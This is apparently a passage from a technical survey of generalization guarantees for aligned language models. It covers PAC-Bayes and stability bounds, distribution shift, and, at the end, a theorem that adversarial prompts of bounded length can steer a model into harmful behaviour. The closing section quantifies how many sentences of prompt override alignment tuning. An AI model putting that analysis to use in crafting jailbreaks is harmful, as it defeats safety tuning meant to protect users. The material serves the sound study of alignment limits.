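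An ordinary GPT-2 of the same size predicts text much better than the compressed model, with a loss on held-out documents of 4.35 bits compared with 10.53. But its bound is 70.76 bits, which is too high to be informative. So only the compressed model has a meaningful guarantee, and it often writes ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues obtained similar bounds for models with up to 849 million parameters.

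The same group raised the limit on model size to 70 billion parameters in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024). They counted tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, but Azuma's, a related inequality for sequences, does. Their dataset for Meta's LLaMA2 models has 1.2 trillion tokens. With so much data, they didn't need special training and only had to round each parameter of the finished model to two bits.

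A rough calculation shows why a bound can work for a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bits each, the parameters take up 140 billion bits, or 97 billion nats. Dividing by twice the 1.2 trillion training tokens and taking the square root gives a penalty of about 20 percentage points. The published bound on top-1 error is 58.26% for this model and 47.50% for the 7-billion-parameter version. With 60,000 prompts instead of 1.2 trillion tokens, the same formula would give a penalty of about 90,000 percentage points.

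Another limitation of the token-level bound is that it gives no guarantee about unseen prompts. It averages over the contexts already in the data and imagines drawing the next token again after each one. Lotfi and colleagues state that it doesn't cover data with different contexts, and a new prompt is a different context. They argue that the quantity it bounds is still informative, since the next token is often hard to predict even in a familiar context. An estimate of that quantity correlated at 97.9% with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks, but this was observed in only a few models and doesn't extend the theorem to new prompts.

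The chat versions of LLaMA2 had looser bounds than the versions without chat tuning. These bounds apply to the loss for predicting the next token of the dataset's text, and tuning a model for dialogue makes it worse at that. A bound on this loss can therefore loosen while the model gets better at dialogue.

### Tuning by choosing a text prompt

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters, by searching for an instruction to place before each user's message. The bounds are much tighter for this kind of tuning because there are far fewer candidates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$ possible 20-token instructions, and the logarithm of that number is only 216 nats. With 60,000 prompts, the standard formula gives a margin of 4.3 points. If there were no failures on the sample, the limit on the failure rate is about 0.37%.

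A good prior shrinks the penalty further. Most strings of 20 tokens are gibberish, so we can use a language model's probabilities as the prior, which puts most of the weight on natural sentences. Madras and colleagues credit this 2023 idea to Akinwande and colleagues, and report that with thousands of labelled examples it gave bounds within a few percentage points of the true error on image classification.

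Madras and colleagues tried the harder case of only 150 to 300 examples. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech, and searched for the instruction with the lowest error bound. To make the prior more specific to the task, they first gave the language model a sentence explaining it. The search chose "Is this hate speech?", which is only 17.4 nats from that prior. Its error on test comments was 11.2%, and the bound, at 90% confidence, was 46.8%, slightly better than a coin flip. A search for accuracy alone produced a long instruction, 83.3 nats from the prior. It had the lowest training error of all, 8.7%, but a test error of 14.1% and a bound of 163%. With so few comments, the test errors are too close to rank with confidence, but they fit the theory's prediction that a long instruction can fit the sample by luck.

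Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, published in September, prove how the sample size has to grow with the length of the instruction. (They call the instruction the prompt and the user's message the query.) They count an example as a success if the model's loss on the correct answer is below some threshold. For a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the success rates on the sample and over the source differ by at most

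$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for every instruction of up to $L$ tokens. For 20 tokens and 60,000 examples this is 17 points. Counting candidates gave 4.3, so the constants here aren't the best available.

A new result points in the other direction. If $L$ is at least $n(2-\ln\varepsilon)/\ln T$, there is a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) and a source for which, with probability $1-\varepsilon$, some instruction of length $L$ has success rates on the sample and over the source that differ by at least $1-\varepsilon$. For 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 610 tokens are enough. The proof builds a network in which the instruction specifies which examples to get right, so each possible sample has an instruction that works only for that sample. Nobody would deliberately train such a network, and instructions found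 by a sensible search on an ordinary model may generalize much better. Still, the result rules out any general guarantee for instructions that are long relative to the sample.

System prompts can run to thousands of tokens. If developers chose a 2,000-token system prompt by its results on 60,000 user prompts, a bound based on the number of possible system prompts would allow a gap of 42 percentage points between those results and the results on new prompts from the same source.

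### Stability and the reward that RLHF achieves

Another family of bounds relies on algorithmic stability rather than on counting models. Stability measures how much the trained model changes if we replace one training example and train again. If replacing a single prompt hardly changes the model, the model should do about as well on that prompt as on a new one from the same source.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply this to the objective of reward minus a KL penalty. They represent each prompt-answer pair by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,y)\rangle$. The tuned model has the closed form derived earlier, with learned weights $\theta$ in place of $\theta^*$. Training uses the true reward, so the analysis leaves out errors from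 a learned reward model.

They call training uniformly stable at level $s$ if replacing one training prompt changes the objective by at most $s$ at every possible prompt. The gap between the training objective and its average over the source is then at most of order $s \ln n \ln(1/\delta)$, plus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their main theorem shows that $s$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves the bound, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of features doesn't appear directly in the bound.

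The theorem depends on a condition called feature coverage. For any prompt and any answer, the feature vector must lie almost entirely within the directions in which the features of the model's answers vary on the training prompts. The remainder can be no longer than a constant divided by $n$. This must hold even for prompts that are very improbable under the source, because uniform stability concerns the worst prompt.

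The earlier example with two features, a dangerous topic and the word "kill", shows how easily this condition fails. If every training prompt has both features, the answers vary only along the direction $(1,1)$. A harmless question about killing a Python process has the feature vector $(0,1)$ for a refusal. Its closest match in the training direction is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which leaves a remainder of length 0.71. Ten thousand more training prompts of the same kind wouldn't shorten that remainder, but a few prompts with only one of the two features would remove it. The condition therefore depends more on the variety of the training prompts than on their number. If the features include one for Swahili, a training set without Swahili would fail in the same way.

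The constants are large even when coverage is perfect. Suppose that the feature vectors and $\theta^*$ have length at most 1, that $\beta = 1$, and that the features vary equally in ten directions, as much as those lengths allow. For 60,000 prompts, the theorem then gives a gap of about 13, although the reward only ranges from −1 to 1. Reducing the gap to 0.1 would take about 4 billion prompts. Li and colleagues also cover training by gradient steps, but to match the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, their theorem needs $n^2$ steps for the full-batch method and $n^4$ steps for the method that uses one prompt per step, which is about $10^{19}$ steps for 60,000 prompts.

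Li and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation, with 24 and 32 features and no language model. The measured gap fell in line with $1/\sqrt{n}$, which supports the algebra but can't show whether real features satisfy the coverage condition. They warn that applying the guarantees to safety-critical uses without allowing for errors in the linear model could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

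### KL divergence from an ideal model

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from an ideal model $\pi^*$ and assumes that people's preferences reveal it. A person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \big(\pi^*(b \mid x)/\pi^*(a \mid x)\big)^{\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly a difference in probability affects the choice. Training picks the model $\hat\pi$ that best predicts $n$ recorded comparisons, from a finite class $\Pi$ that contains $\pi^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result satisfies

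$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big] \le A \cdot \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The rate of $1/n$ is better than $1/\sqrt{n}$, since twice the data halves the bound. The paper's main text hides part of the constant $A$, but the proof in its appendix gives an explicit value. It depends on $\gamma$, on a coverage coefficient $C$ and on a number $R$. The coefficient $C$ compares the answers in the comparison data with those that the ideal model would give. $R$ limits how far the log-probability of any answer can be from its average over the answers in the data:

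$$A = \max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\; \frac{e^{4R}-1-4R}{16R^2}\Big)\cdot \frac{16\,(2R^2e^{4R}+3)\,e^{4\gamma R}\,C}{\gamma^2}.$$

With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $C = 1$, the constant is about 164,000. For a class of $e^{1{,}000}$ models, 60,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound is about 2,700 nats. The paper's assumptions already imply that the divergence can't exceed $4R$, or 4 nats, and the theorem improves on that limit only with more than about 41 million comparisons.

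Moreover, $R = 1$ is far too optimistic. It implies that the probability of every possible answer is within a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, of what it would be if all answers were equally likely. A model like that would write random strings of tokens. In any usable language model, a sensible answer is many orders of magnitude more probable than a random string, so $R$ would have to be far larger. Even $R = 2$ raises the constant to about 3.9 billion. *Beyond RLHF* lists the exponential dependence on $R$ as a problem for future work. Its experiments on summarization and chat show that the proposed training methods compete well with established ones, but they don't test the size of the bound.

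### The alignment dimension

The bound closest to covering harmful answers applies to a procedure that selects one of several drafts. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (August 2026), Hanneke, Wang and Xu assume that every answer is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). The reference model writes $k$ answers to a new prompt, and a learned rule selects one. The rule is learned from training prompts for which people have marked each of $k$ answers as good or bad, and it fails if it selects a bad answer.

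Hanneke and colleagues assume that the true reward function belongs to a given class, and prove that this kind of learning is possible if and only if the class has a finite alignment dimension. To define this dimension, take $d$ triples, each made up of a prompt and two answers to it. Suppose that, however we choose one answer from each triple, some reward function in the class marks all the chosen answers as good and all the others as bad. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which such a set of triples exists.

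For example, suppose the two answers are a refusal and a compliant answer. If the class contains a rule for every way of sorting 1,000 prompts into those to refuse and those to answer, its dimension is at least 1,000. Someone who knows the right choice for 999 of the prompts then still knows nothing about the right choice for the last one. If instead every rule in the class accepts a refusal to any prompt, and these are the only two answers, the dimension is zero. No training is needed, because the procedure picks a refusal whenever the drafts include one. It would over-refuse constantly, but under these rules that isn't a failure.

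The general method learns to compare two answers, then runs a tournament among the drafts and returns the one with the most wins. If every comparison between a good and a bad draft is correct, a good draft wins, because each good draft beats all the bad ones and a bad draft can beat only other bad ones. The method can still fail if a comparison is wrong or if all the drafts are bad. To limit the second risk, the theorem assumes that the reference model gives a good answer with at least some fixed probability on practically every prompt from the source.

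If that probability is 0.8, ten drafts are enough for a target of 0.1%. For an alignment dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, it is then enough to have about 130 million training prompts, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. People would have to mark ten answers for each prompt. Hanneke and colleagues analyse three example classes, which have dimensions of 0, 0 and 1. It is hard to say what the dimension would be for the rules that a real refusal policy might contain.

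### From loss, reward and KL to harmful answers

| Result | What the bound limits | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, by document | Next-token loss or error | New documents from the same source |
| Lotfi and colleagues, by token | Next-token loss or error | Contexts already in the data |
| Madras and colleagues | Classification error | New examples from the same source |
| Yu and colleagues | Gap in the share of examples with low loss | New examples from the same source |
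| Li and colleagues | Gap in reward minus KL penalty | New prompts from the same source, on average |
| *Beyond RLHF* | KL from the ideal to the learned model | New prompts from the same source, on average |
| Hanneke and colleagues | Chance of selecting a bad answer | New prompts from the same source, on average |

None of the computed bounds uses harmful compliance as its loss. Next-token loss is the furthest from it, because web text includes harmful instructions and a model scores better by predicting them well. The averages are also too coarse to detect harmful compliance. If harmful requests and their answers account for 1% of all tokens, changing all those answers from refusal to compliance can alter the top-1 error by at most one percentage point.

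A bound on the reward objective can allow a much higher rate of harmful answers than the optimal model has. A model's shortfall from the best objective value is $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimal model, so an average shortfall of 0.01 with $\beta = 0.1$ means an average divergence of 0.1 nats. If the optimal model gives harmful answers once in a million, a model with that divergence could give them about 1.2% of the time. This example assumes that the optimal model is safe, which depends on the reward.

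*Beyond RLHF* bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, from the ideal model to the learned one, which is easier to convert into a failure rate. If the ideal model practically never gives a harmful answer, the learned model's average failure rate is at most about the average divergence in nats. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 0.1% therefore requires a bound of 0.001 nats, which would take about 165 billion comparisons with $R = 1$ and the other values used above.

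If "bad" meant "harmful", the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues would limit harmful answers, but only for their selection procedure and only if the true rule is in the class. PAC-Bayes bounds are the most flexible, since they apply to any loss between 0 and 1. A developer could mark each training answer as harmful or not and directly bound the average failure rate. But this is the calculation with 60,000 prompts, in which a model with no training failures and only 180 bytes of tuning could still fail on up to 1.7% of new prompts.

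## What happens to the bounds when new prompts come from a different source?

Suppose a team has proved that its model's failure rate is at most 0.1% on prompts from the training source, and then launches its product in another country. The model is the same, so its failure rate $p(x)$ at any particular prompt is too, but the mix of prompts is different. If the two mixes overlap enough, the old guarantee implies a weaker one for the new source.

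### The density-ratio rule

Let $D(x)$ be the probability of a prompt under the training source and $D'(x)$ its probability under the new one. The density ratio $D'(x)/D(x)$ is how many times more likely the prompt has become. If it never exceeds $C$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D'}[p(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\,\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}\,p(x) \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)].$$

If no prompt is more than $C$ times as likely under the new source as under the old one, the failure rate can rise at most $C$-fold. *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) describes this change of measure as the standard argument for transfer between sources.

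The failure rate can reach the limit that the rule gives. Suppose that one training prompt in 1,000 is in Swahili, but one new prompt in 20 is, and nothing else about the mix changes. Each Swahili prompt is then 50 times as likely as before and every other prompt is slightly less likely, so $C = 50$. If the model fails on all Swahili prompts and no others, like the concentrated model described earlier, its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, which is exactly the rule's limit.

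If the training source contains no Swahili, $C$ is infinite and the rule gives no limit, even if only one new prompt in a million is in Swahili. A second rule still gives a limit in this case. Failure rates lie between 0 and 1, so moving a share $v$ of the probability from some prompts to others can raise the average failure rate by at most $v$. This share is the total variation distance between the sources. The table applies both rules to an old failure rate of 0.1% and a new source that is 5% Swahili.

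| Swahili share in training | $C$ | Limit from $C$ | Limit from total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 50% | 5.1% |
| None | infinite | none | 5.1% |

Adding $v$ helps only when the unfamiliar prompts are a small share of the new source. If all the new prompts were in Swahili and none of the training prompts were, both rules would be vacuous.

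A loose bound on the training source also loosens the bound on the new source. The best bound for the team with 60,000 prompts was 1.7%. Multiplying that by 50 gives 85%, while adding the total variation distance to it gives 6.6%.

Nobody knows $C$ for real prompts, and it could easily be very large, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of a 100-token prompt is 5% more likely under the new source, the whole prompt is about 130 times as likely.

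A team that records the language of its test prompts can often do better than either rule. A fresh test of 60,000 prompts from the old source would include about 60 in Swahili. If the model failed on none of them, the team could be 95% confident that its failure rate in Swahili is at most about 4.9%. Swahili prompts would contribute at most 0.24 percentage points to the failure rate under the new source, assuming Swahili speakers ask similar things in both places.

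### A theorem for preference tuning

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) extend the density-ratio rule to models tuned on human preferences. Their data are $N$ independent comparisons between pairs of answers. They assume that the true reward lies between 0 and $R$ and belongs to the class of reward functions searched during training.

Their method tunes the model against a pessimistic reward model, which scores the tuned model's answers as low as possible while still fitting the comparisons fairly well. This discourages answers that score well only because the data contain nothing like them. In practice, this means adding the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answers to the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss.

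Their Theorem 5.3 compares the result with any competing model $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the competitor's average true reward is higher by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(K^2+1)\sqrt{\ln(\mathcal{N}/\delta)} \;+\; 4\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]}{4\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class closely, and $K$ is the coverage coefficient. Each reward function in the class has an average error in estimating the competitor's advantage over a baseline model, and a root-mean-square error on the comparisons in the data. $K$ is the largest ratio of the first error to the second in the class. It is large if a reward function could look accurate on the data and still be badly wrong about the competitor's answers.

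When one answer is far better than the other, nearly everyone picks it, so the choices hardly show how much better it is. The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ reflects this. It is about 14 for $R = 1$, 22,000 for $R = 5$ and 485 million for $R = 10$.

If the reward is 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, the theorem bounds a difference in failure rates. With 60,000 comparisons, perfect coverage ($K = 1$) and $\ln(\mathcal{N}/\delta) = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 2.2 even without the KL term, although the difference can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 29 million comparisons.

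Corollary 5.8 extends the result to a new source of prompts if the density ratio is at most some finite $C$. The competitor is now the model that gives the best possible answer to every prompt. No model can beat it on any prompt, so the shortfall is never negative and the change of measure works as it does for failure rates. The new bound is proportional to $C/\sqrt{N}$, so with $C = 50$ the team would need 2,500 times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee as before.

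### Checking the condition with a plot

Liu and colleagues tested their models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks whose prompts come from a different source than the training data. To check the density-ratio condition, they used an OpenAI model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the training embeddings vary most, then plotted all the prompts along them. They concluded from the plots that the condition "approximately holds".

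A plot like this can reveal a problem if new prompts land where there are no training prompts, but it can't establish that the ratio is bounded. Prompts that land on the same spot may still differ in the other 1,534 directions, and the choice of axes can hide the differences that matter most. Suppose one direction encoded Swahili and every training prompt had a zero there. Both axes come from the training prompts alone, so neither would include that direction, and it would not affect where Swahili prompts appear in the plot.

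Small differences between the old and new sources also add up across many directions. Kalavasis and colleagues note that the density ratio between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions grows exponentially with the squared distance between their centres. If the centres differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 1,536 directions, the distributions look the same along any one direction. Yet the squared density ratio averages about 4.7 million under the old source, and the ratio has no upper limit.

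Even in the full space, overlapping points show only that both sources produce such prompts, and $C$ depends on how often each source produces them. A random sample of 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval 2.0, has a 45% chance of containing no prompts of a kind that makes up one in 1,000 of its source.

The benchmark scores are better evidence of transfer than the plots. With one of the two reference models, the new method scored 7.38 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.09 for the reference model and 7.28 for DPO. So the tuning improved answers to prompts from a different source, which we can tell without knowing $C$. But the scores mostly measure helpfulness, and they can't show whether refusals would transfer too.

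### Error, divergence and the best joint rule

An older theory replaces the density ratio with a distance that developers can estimate from unlabelled prompts. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study classifiers, which sort inputs into two groups. A model that can only refuse or comply is a classifier, and its error is the share of prompts on which it makes the wrong choice. If $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error of classifier $h$ on the training source and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error on the new one, then

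$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda.$$

The term $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the class achieves on the two sources. The divergence $d$ is twice the largest difference between the two sources in how often a pair of classifiers from the class disagrees.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest total error. On the training source, $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of prompts. Moving to the new source raises their disagreement by at most $d/2$. Adding the error of $h^*$ on the new source gives the bound.

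Ben-David and colleagues prefer this divergence to total variation and KL because nobody can estimate those accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Developers can approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, but the allowance for sampling error is still large. That allowance depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 10 and 60,000 prompts from each source, the published formula adds 25 percentage points to the bound.

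Language models are a far richer class, which can distinguish nearly any two sources. For example, one model might refuse every prompt, and another every prompt except those in Swahili. If the old source has no Swahili prompts and the new one has only Swahili prompts, the two models never disagree on the old source and always disagree on the new one, so $d = 2$ and the bound is vacuous. A class that couldn't recognise Swahili might have a small $d$, but its $\lambda$ might be large. Developers would also need labelled prompts from the new source to measure $\lambda$, and they could use those prompts to test the model directly.

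### When no relation between the sources is assumed

A better learning algorithm can't remove the need for these terms, which is the main result of *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010). The paper considers any algorithm that receives labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled ones from the new. Many methods assume covariate shift, meaning that the right label for each input is the same under both sources. The theorems show that this assumption isn't enough, even when combined with either a small divergence or the existence of one classifier that does well on both sources.

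One of their examples uses points on a line and classifiers that label everything to the left of a cut 1 and everything to the right 0. The old source produces evenly spaced points, all correctly labelled 0. The new source produces points midway between them, all correctly labelled 1. No point has two different labels, so covariate shift holds. The divergence shrinks towards zero as the spacing gets finer, but the classifier that fits the old source perfectly is wrong on practically every new point.

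If each source had a tiny chance of producing the other's points, $C$ would be finite but the outcome would be the same. Reweighting the old examples to resemble the new source isn't safe either. The same paper describes pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, but reweighting greatly reduces the error in one and greatly increases it in the other.

More data may not help when the number of possible inputs is huge. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. There are more possible 20-token prompts than anyone could collect. They also find settings where most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the new source, which cost much less.

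Restricting the model can sometimes make up for a lack of overlap. For polynomials of degree $k$, Kalavasis and colleagues bound the squared error on the new source using the inverse ratio $D/D'$, provided the new source has a suitably regular (log-concave) shape. If training covers only the left half of an interval and the new source covers all of it evenly, $C$ is infinite but the inverse ratio is only 2. The bound is possible because a polynomial of fixed degree with a tiny error on one half can't have an arbitrarily large error on the other.

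Neural networks don't have this property in general. In one demonstration, a degree-20 polynomial and a six-layer network both learned a wavy surface from points in a small rectangle. The polynomial continued the pattern over much of the area outside the rectangle, but the network failed completely there. Even the simplest polynomials can fail when features are yes-or-no. If a feature has the same value throughout training, an error that depends only on that feature can be zero in training and large elsewhere. Whether a prompt is in Swahili could be such a feature, as it was for the feature-coverage condition.

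### Learners that may abstain

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) get a guarantee for any new source by letting the classifier reject some inputs instead of labelling them. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from the training source and $n$ unlabelled inputs from the new one, and returns a classifier and a set of inputs to reject. With high probability, the share of training-source inputs rejected and the share of new inputs accepted but misclassified add up to a small number.

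Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier $h$ in the usual way. It then looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with $h$ on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many new ones. The training data can't determine which of the two is right, so the algorithm rejects every input on which they disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

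For VC dimension $d$, the sum of errors and rejections is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. Ignoring constants, $d = 10$ and $n = 60{,}000$ give about 1.3%, compared with about 0.02% for the single-source rate, $d/n$. The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class is always right. If the best one is wrong on 0.1% of inputs under both sources, the sum may have to be of order $\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3%.

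The weakness is that the rejection rate on the new source can exceed the rate on the training source by as much as the total variation distance between the two. A system trained only in English could meet the guarantee by rejecting every Swahili prompt. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejecting prompts unevenly can be harmful, and recommend collecting more varied training data in such cases.

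The learner also needs to see a batch of new inputs before it decides which to reject. Otherwise an attacker could find one input that causes a mistake and repeat it indefinitely. In a batch, the repeats form a cluster that the learner can detect. A version of the theorem covers even an attacker who knows everything about $h$ when choosing the batch. A chatbot has to answer each prompt immediately, so its developers could run such a check only on past prompts, after some harmful answers would have gone out.

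### Testing the new source first

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), by Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, describes a learner that accepts or rejects the new source as a whole. The learner runs a test on labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new source. If the test passes, the learner returns a classifier with guaranteed low error on the new source. If the test fails, there is no guarantee. The definition requires the test to pass with high probability when the two sources are the same, which rules out a test that always fails.

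No such learner can guarantee an error much below $\lambda$, the best joint error, so a low error guarantee still requires a rule that works on both sources. The known efficient algorithms cover simple classes and particular training distributions. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), for instance, studies regions bounded by several flat surfaces. For some other classes, such as convex sets under a Gaussian distribution, testable learning is provably harder than ordinary learning. Neither paper covers anything as complicated as a language model.

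### Tuning for the worst nearby source

During tuning, developers can also prepare for a shift in the source of prompts. Distributionally robust methods minimise the loss under the worst source within some distance of the training source. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) develops versions that use KL divergence, the related chi-squared divergence, or Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

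The choice of distance determines which shifts the method can cover. Raising the share of Swahili prompts from 0.1% to 5% gives a KL divergence of 0.148 nats from the old source to the new. If a model fails on 0.1% of old prompts, the worst possible failure rate under any source within that distance is also 5%. But if a source includes any prompts in a language absent from training, it is infinitely far away in KL and in chi-squared. A set built around the training examples with either measure therefore contains only reweightings of those examples. A Wasserstein set can include new prompts, but someone has to define the distance between a Swahili request and an English one.

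Sahu and Wells prove that the squared error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is now the number of features, and they improve this rate to $d/n$ with a sharper analysis. They assume that rewards are linear in the features and that the data cover all of them. These results bound the error in finding the robust solution, but that solution could still have a high failure rate. In experiments, their methods did better than earlier robust and ordinary ones on unseen mixtures of preferences. This is a different kind of shift because it changes which answers people want as well as which prompts they send.

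### Sampling requirements instead of prompts

In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, proposed a framework called Aligned-PAC learning, which could in principle cover a language missing from the training prompts. Its basic unit is a requirement, made up of a loss $\ell$, a source of examples $D$ and a threshold $\tau$ for the average loss. One requirement might be that the model gives harmful answers to at most 1% of harmful requests in Swahili, and another might be the same for Korean. Requirements come from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$, and the aim is a model $h$ with a low probability of violating a random one:

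$$\Pr_{(\ell, D, \tau) \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\Big].$$

A Swahili prompt may have zero probability under the training source. But if the known distribution $\mathcal{T}$ can produce the Swahili requirement, that requirement is an unseen draw from $\mathcal{T}$, and sampling arguments work again, applied to requirements instead of prompts.

Testing a finished model takes fairly few answers. The tester draws fresh requirements, collects answers for each and accepts the model only if it meets every threshold. With 120 requirements and 139 answers for each, about 17,000 in total, a model that misses the threshold by more than five percentage points on over 5% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points raises the total to about 42 million answers. Even then, the guarantee is an average over requirements, so a model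 that always fails in Swahili could pass if Swahili has little weight in $\mathcal{T}$.

Training a model to meet the requirements is harder. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method that repeatedly trains a model, puts more weight on the requirements it violates and trains another. The final system picks one of these models at random each time. The theorem assumes that a single model could satisfy almost every requirement by a margin, and that each round of training comes close to the best model for its weights. For 100 requirements, 95% confidence and a net margin of 0.1, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds.

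That theorem covers only the requirements used in training. In general, it is an open problem how many requirements a developer needs to train on before success extends to unseen ones. The choice of $\mathcal{T}$ also matters, because a large collection of near-identical requirements could leave out the languages or topics on which the model fails.

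## Why do some theorems say tuning cannot make every prompt safe?

The bounds so far are averages, so they offer little protection against someone who searches for a prompt that makes the model fail. Two papers from 2024 prove that, under certain assumptions, such a prompt still exists or probably exists after fine-tuning. Both start from the idea that tuning makes harmful answers rarer without removing them. The formula for the tuned distribution supports this when rewards are bounded, because tuning then divides an answer's probability by at most $e^{R/\beta}$, and a positive probability never becomes zero. Both theorems also need other assumptions, which are much easier to doubt.

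### A mixture of two components

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved distribution over texts, $P_+$, and an ill-behaved one, $P_-$:

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the ill-behaved component's share of the mixture before anyone enters a prompt. The mixture works as if a weighted coin picked one component at the start and that component then produced the whole text. This setup is meant to reflect training data that come from many sources, some abusive or misleading.

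A prompt $s$ is the beginning of a text, so it is evidence about which component is at work. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved component after the prompt are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 in 10,000 and the prompt is 10,000 times more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, the next sentence is about equally likely to come from either component. The model then behaves badly about half the time, even though its parameters haven't changed.

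The prompt length needed depends on how quickly text separates the two components. Wolf and colleagues measure this rate by a number $\beta$, in nats per sentence, which is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. In texts that $P_-$ generates, the logarithm of $P_-/P_+$ must grow by more than $\beta$ per sentence on average, however long the text already is. After $n$ sentences its average is therefore more than $\beta n$, so at least one text must exceed $\beta n$ and, used as a prompt, multiply the odds by at least $e^{\beta n}$.

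With $\beta = 1$, about 9 sentences offset a weight of 1 in 10,000, and about 18 offset a weight of 1 in 100 million. The table gives the weight of the ill-behaved component after a prompt in which each sentence adds exactly 1 nat.

| Sentences in the prompt | Starting from 1 in 10,000 | Starting from 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.00015% |
| 9 | 45% | 0.008% |
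| 14 | 99.2% | 1.2% |
| 18 | 99.98% | 40% |
| 23 | over 99.99% | 99% |

Tuning that makes $\alpha$ 10,000 times smaller greatly reduces the failure rate without a prompt, but it lengthens the prompt needed to cause a failure by only about nine sentences.

### The theorem and some common defences

To state the theorem, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question. They assume that $\alpha$ is above zero, that the separation exceeds $\beta$ at every length, and that the ill-behaved component's expected score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt of

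$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 13 sentences for a weight of 1 in 10,000 and 22 for 1 in 100 million. These are upper limits, so shorter prompts may be enough.

Under similar but somewhat stronger assumptions, a protective system prompt raises the guaranteed length roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to write more in total.

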